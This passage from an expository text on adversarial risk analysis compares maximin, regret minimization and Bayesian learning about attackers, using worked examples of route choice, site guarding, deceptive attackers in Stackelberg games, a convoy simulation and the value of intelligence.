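Suppose the user has always bought the key and has been attacked on 5% of trips. The criminal can see whether the user has the key, so the probability of an attack may depend on it. If the user ignores this and assumes a probability of 0.05 either way, going without the key has an expected utility of −8.1, compared with −8.9 for buying it, and the key appears not to be worth buying. But if going without it raised the probability even to 0.06, the user would do better to keep buying it.

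*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same danger for a military planner who places assets against a fixed distribution of threats. An adversary who sees the placement can concentrate on whatever is most exposed. The paper proposes choosing the best placement, updating the threats to reflect the adversary's response, and repeating until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed.

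This procedure might never settle on a decision. In the earlier example with two sites worth 3 and 2, suppose the attacker can see which site has the guard. If the defender guards site 1, the attacker goes to site 2, so the defender moves the guard there and the attacker goes back to site 1. The defender can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each decision. The defender would lose 2 by guarding site 1 and 3 by guarding site 2, and so should keep the guard at site 1.

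### Planning for the worst distribution

An uncertainty set is a range of action distributions that the defender cannot rule out. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the decision with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set, a rule called maximin.

If the computer user cannot rule out any probability of an attack, the worst case for the cheap route is a certain attack. Its expected utility is then −162.32 without the key and −111.50 with it. Both are worse than the safe route's −89.02, so the user should take the safe route. But if the user knows that the key keeps the probability of an attack below 0.79, the worst case with the key is slightly better than −89.02, and the user should buy the key even without knowing anything about $p_1$.

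In Brown and Cox's two-target example, splitting the defence keeps expected deaths to 144,000 whatever the attacker can find out, while protecting only plan B's target could leave them at 342,000. They add that the rule follows from axioms for rational choice, that it reduces to maximizing expected utility when the set of distributions contains only one, and that it is often easier to compute.

A Bayesian would object that the rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the user believes that $p_2$ is probably about 0.01 but cannot rule out 1. At 0.01, buying the key is as bad as losing €57,000 for certain, yet a user who follows the rule would pay €150,000 for the safe route. Banks and colleagues similarly complain that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

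Supporters of the rule could answer that a user with good reason to believe the figure of 0.01 should use a smaller set. However, the choice then depends on where the edge of the set lies. A limit of 0.78 on $p_2$ favours the key and one of 0.80 favours the safe route, so the user still has to judge a probability. That judgement may be easier, since people can often say that a probability is below some limit even when they cannot say what it is.

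A larger set also gives a weaker guarantee. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves for a related problem that the worst-case utility of a decision never rises as the opponent's possible interference grows. In the routing example, the best guaranteed utility is −36 if $p_2$ is at most 0.3, −57 if it is at most 0.5, and −89 if it has no limit.

### Minimizing regret

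Under another rule, the defender chooses the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. A decision's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best decision, given the true probabilities.

Suppose the user assumes only that the key never makes an attack more likely:

| Decision | Worst expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −89.02 | 89.02 |
| Cheap route, no key | −162.32 | 158.84 |
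| Cheap route with key | −111.50 | 22.48 |

Maximin favours the safe route, but minimizing regret favours the key. The user would regret the safe route most if the criminal was never going to attack, because the unprotected route would then have cost nothing. The user would regret the key most if the criminal was certain to attack anyway, but even then the safe route would have been only 22.48 better.

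*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies both rules to a defender who chooses among encryption algorithms without knowing the attacker's budget. It suggests that planning for the strongest possible attacker may be more cautious than necessary.

### Testing a recommendation against other models of the attacker

Analysts can also use regret to check a decision they have made. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) recommends calculating the regret of the chosen defence for many plausible combinations of the attacker's utilities and beliefs. If the regret is always small, the defender does not need to know which combination is right.

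Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, make this check part of a longer procedure. The analyst first solves the problem as if the attacker's utilities and beliefs were known, then varies them. If the best decision changes, the analyst replaces the fixed values with distributions and repeats the check. If the best decision still changes, the analyst looks for more information and minimizes regret only as a last resort.

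They illustrate this with a variant of the routing problem in which the safe route costs 100,000 instead of 150,000. With fixed values, the attacker attacks whether or not the defender buys protection, so the safe route is best. But the attacker's expected utility from attacking the protected route is 1.001, compared with 1 for not attacking, so a tiny change in the inputs could reverse the prediction. In 1,000 random variations, the protected route was best in 45% of cases, the safe route in 31% and the unprotected route in 24%.

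When distributions were used instead, the probability of an attack was 0.41 on the protected route and 0.76 on the unprotected one. The protected route was now best, with an expected utility of −14.7, compared with −20.1 for the safe route and −81.2 for the unprotected one. It remained best in all 100 further variations.

The first check was more demanding than the second because it varied the attacker's characteristics across their whole ranges. The second kept the same ranges and varied only the probabilities of the values within them, so it could not show what would happen if the ranges were wrong. A break-even calculation is more informative here. The protected route is better than the safe one as long as the probability of an attack on the protected route is below about 0.62, which leaves a reasonable margin above 0.41.

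Analysts can combine these approaches with the models from earlier sections. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012) applies robust optimization to a level-k model of the attacker. *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information* (Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo, 2020) develops ways to describe an attacker's likely actions when the analyst knows only some of the attacker's characteristics. In its case study, an attacker searches for a military supply company with drones so that artillery can target it.

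As in the earlier three-site example, partial information can rule out an action. If a rational attacker's utility is always between 3 and 5 for attacking site X and between 1 and 2 for attacking site Y, every distribution in the uncertainty set should give site Y a probability of zero.

### Learning from past attacks

If the defender faces the same problem repeatedly, the attacker's past actions can narrow the distribution. Banks and colleagues suggest a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary past observations. If the prior counts action *i* as having happened $\alpha_i$ times, and the defender has since seen it $x_i$ times, its probability next time is

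$$p(a_i) = \frac{\alpha_i + x_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + x_j)}$$

Suppose the computer user gives the estimate of 0.23 the weight of five past trips with the key, so the prior counts are 1.15 attacks and 3.85 trips without one. If the criminal then attacks on three of the next five trips, the estimate rises to 4.15/10 = 0.415, and the user should still buy the key. Starting from the prior counts, it would take 14 attacks in a row to raise the estimate above 0.79.

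Counting these trips does not change the estimate for the unprotected route. A prior over types of attacker can connect the two:

| | Opportunist | Determined criminal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the type | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Probability of an attack without the key | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Probability of an attack with the key | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

An attack despite the key is much more likely to come from a determined criminal. After one such attack, the probability of that type rises from 0.2 to 0.74, which raises $p_2$ to 0.65 and $p_1$ to 0.82. After a second such attack, $p_2$ is 0.83, and the user should switch to the safe route. The user learns much faster than by counting, partly because the model allows for only two types of criminal.

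### Attackers who exploit a learning defender

Both methods are weaker when the attacker knows that the defender is learning. Suppose a defender always guards whichever of two equally valuable sites has been attacked more often. An attacker who knows this rule and how the defender breaks ties can always attack the other site and never meet a guard. Tossing a coin to choose which site to guard would stop half the attacks. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs longer sequences of attacks that repeatedly mislead a defender who relies on past frequencies, so the defender's losses keep growing.

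An attacker can also fake its preferences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if either target is successfully attacked, but the attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B. The attacker can find out how often each target is guarded, but not where the guard is on a particular day.

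A defender who knew the attacker's preferences would guard A three-quarters of the time. The attacker would then expect to gain 0.75 from either target, and an attack on A would succeed a quarter of the time. If the attacker instead behaves as if the targets were equally valuable, the defender learns to guard each of them half the time. Attacks on A then succeed half the time, and the attacker's expected gain from them doubles to 1.5.

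The defender could have chosen this half-and-half strategy without studying the attacker, because it is the maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in this kind of security game, an attacker who can imitate any type can always do best by steering the defender to a maximin strategy. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a wider class of games, the party being studied can always calculate fake preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal for it.

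The defender can make such imitation less attractive. In the two-target example, it could guard A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time whenever the attacker seems to value them equally. An attacker who really values them equally would then choose B. An impostor would also have to choose B to keep up the pretence, and would gain only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, find a similar remedy for a ranger who patrols two conservation areas against a poacher whose preferences change with black-market prices. The ranger gets an average utility of about 0.25 by allowing for the poacher's deception, compared with 0 by choosing one strategy for both types of poacher.

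These results assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely and knows how the defender will respond to it. The analysis of the two-target example also leaves out what the attacker loses by pretending while the defender is still learning. A criminal who needs money now may be unwilling to pass up good targets for months to mislead the defender. A defender should worry most about deception when the attacker is patient, expects many more encounters and can tell how the defender uses its observations.

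### A convoy facing an unknown opponent

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* tests learning about an opponent's type in a simulation. A convoy moves through a city represented by a grid of 36 intersections. It incurs a penalty for each road it uses and earns a reward the first time it reaches each intersection. The convoy does not know the penalties and rewards in advance, but an insurgent leader does, and before each move he can cut the reward at one neighbouring intersection by 30%.

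A nonstrategic opponent cuts the reward at the best intersection. A strategic one expects the convoy to avoid that intersection, so it usually cuts the reward at the second-best one. The convoy commander starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, with a mean of 0.5, for the probability that the opponent is nonstrategic. A lower reward than expected could mean that the opponent has interfered or that the original estimate was wrong, so the commander uses Bayes' rule to weigh the two explanations.

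If this gives a probability $\gamma$ that the opponent is nonstrategic, the commander changes the prior from Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + γ, β + 1 − γ). For example, if the prior is Beta(1, 1) and $\gamma$ is 0.7 after the first move, the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.7/3 ≈ 0.57. This update is cautious, since the opponents in the simulation never changed type and Bayes' rule alone would therefore have raised the probability to 0.7.

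The researchers used 100 random sets of costs and rewards. For each set, they varied the type of opponent (including none), whether the commander allowed for an opponent, how accurate the commander's initial estimates were, and how far ahead the commander planned. This gave 5,400 runs.

The convoy earned an average of about 70 points when there was no opponent and between 30 and 40 when there was one. Allowing for an opponent raised the average by almost 5 points when there was one and lowered it by about the same amount when there was not. A commander who must either allow for an opponent or assume there is none should therefore allow for one if the probability that there is one is above about 0.5. When there was an opponent, initial estimates that were 10% too high or too low gave almost the same results as accurate ones.

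The gain is modest compared with the 30 to 40 points the opponent took away. The simulation also does not show how much of the gain came from learning, because it included no runs in which the commander allowed for both types but never updated their probabilities. The real opponent was always one of the two types the commander had considered, and the commander knew the exact size of the cut. An insurgent leader who reasoned differently, or who deliberately imitated the other type, would be a harder test.

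### When is intelligence worth its cost?

Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate. If the computer user is already sure that $p_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.9 and $p_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5, paying somebody to narrow those ranges would waste money.

Finding out what this particular criminal will do could be worth something. Suppose that anybody who would attack despite the key would also attack without it. The probabilities of 0.66 and 0.23 then imply three kinds of criminal:

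| What the criminal would do | Probability | User's best decision | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with or without the key | 0.23 | Safe route | −89.02 |
| Attack only if there is no key | 0.43 | Cheap route with key | −3.48 |
| Never attack | 0.34 | Cheap route, no key | 0 |

If the user could learn what kind of criminal they faced before choosing, their average expected utility would be −21.97, compared with −28.32 for buying the key without this information. These utilities are equivalent to certain losses of about €104,500 and €112,600. Because the user's utility curve is exponential, they should pay at most the difference between these losses, only about €8,100, even for perfect information about the criminal.

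Real intelligence is less reliable. Suppose an informant reports whether the criminal would attack despite the key, and is equally reliable whichever answer is true:

| Chance that the report is right | Probability of an attack despite the key, after a warning | Best response to a warning | Most the report is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | Buy the key anyway | €0 |
| 95% | 0.85 | Take the safe route | about €1,900 |
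| 100% | 1 | Take the safe route | about €6,500 |

An informant who is right 80% of the time would not change this user's decision. A warning would more than double the probability of an attack but leave it below the threshold of 0.79, and an all-clear would not justify giving up the key. The informant would have to be right about 93% of the time for a warning to change the decision.

The 2016 chapter on robustness suggests using the same test to decide whether to model another layer of what each side thinks the other expects. For the computer user, more modeling would be worthwhile only if it might raise $p_2$ above 0.79 or show that the criminal is almost as unlikely to attack without the key as with it.
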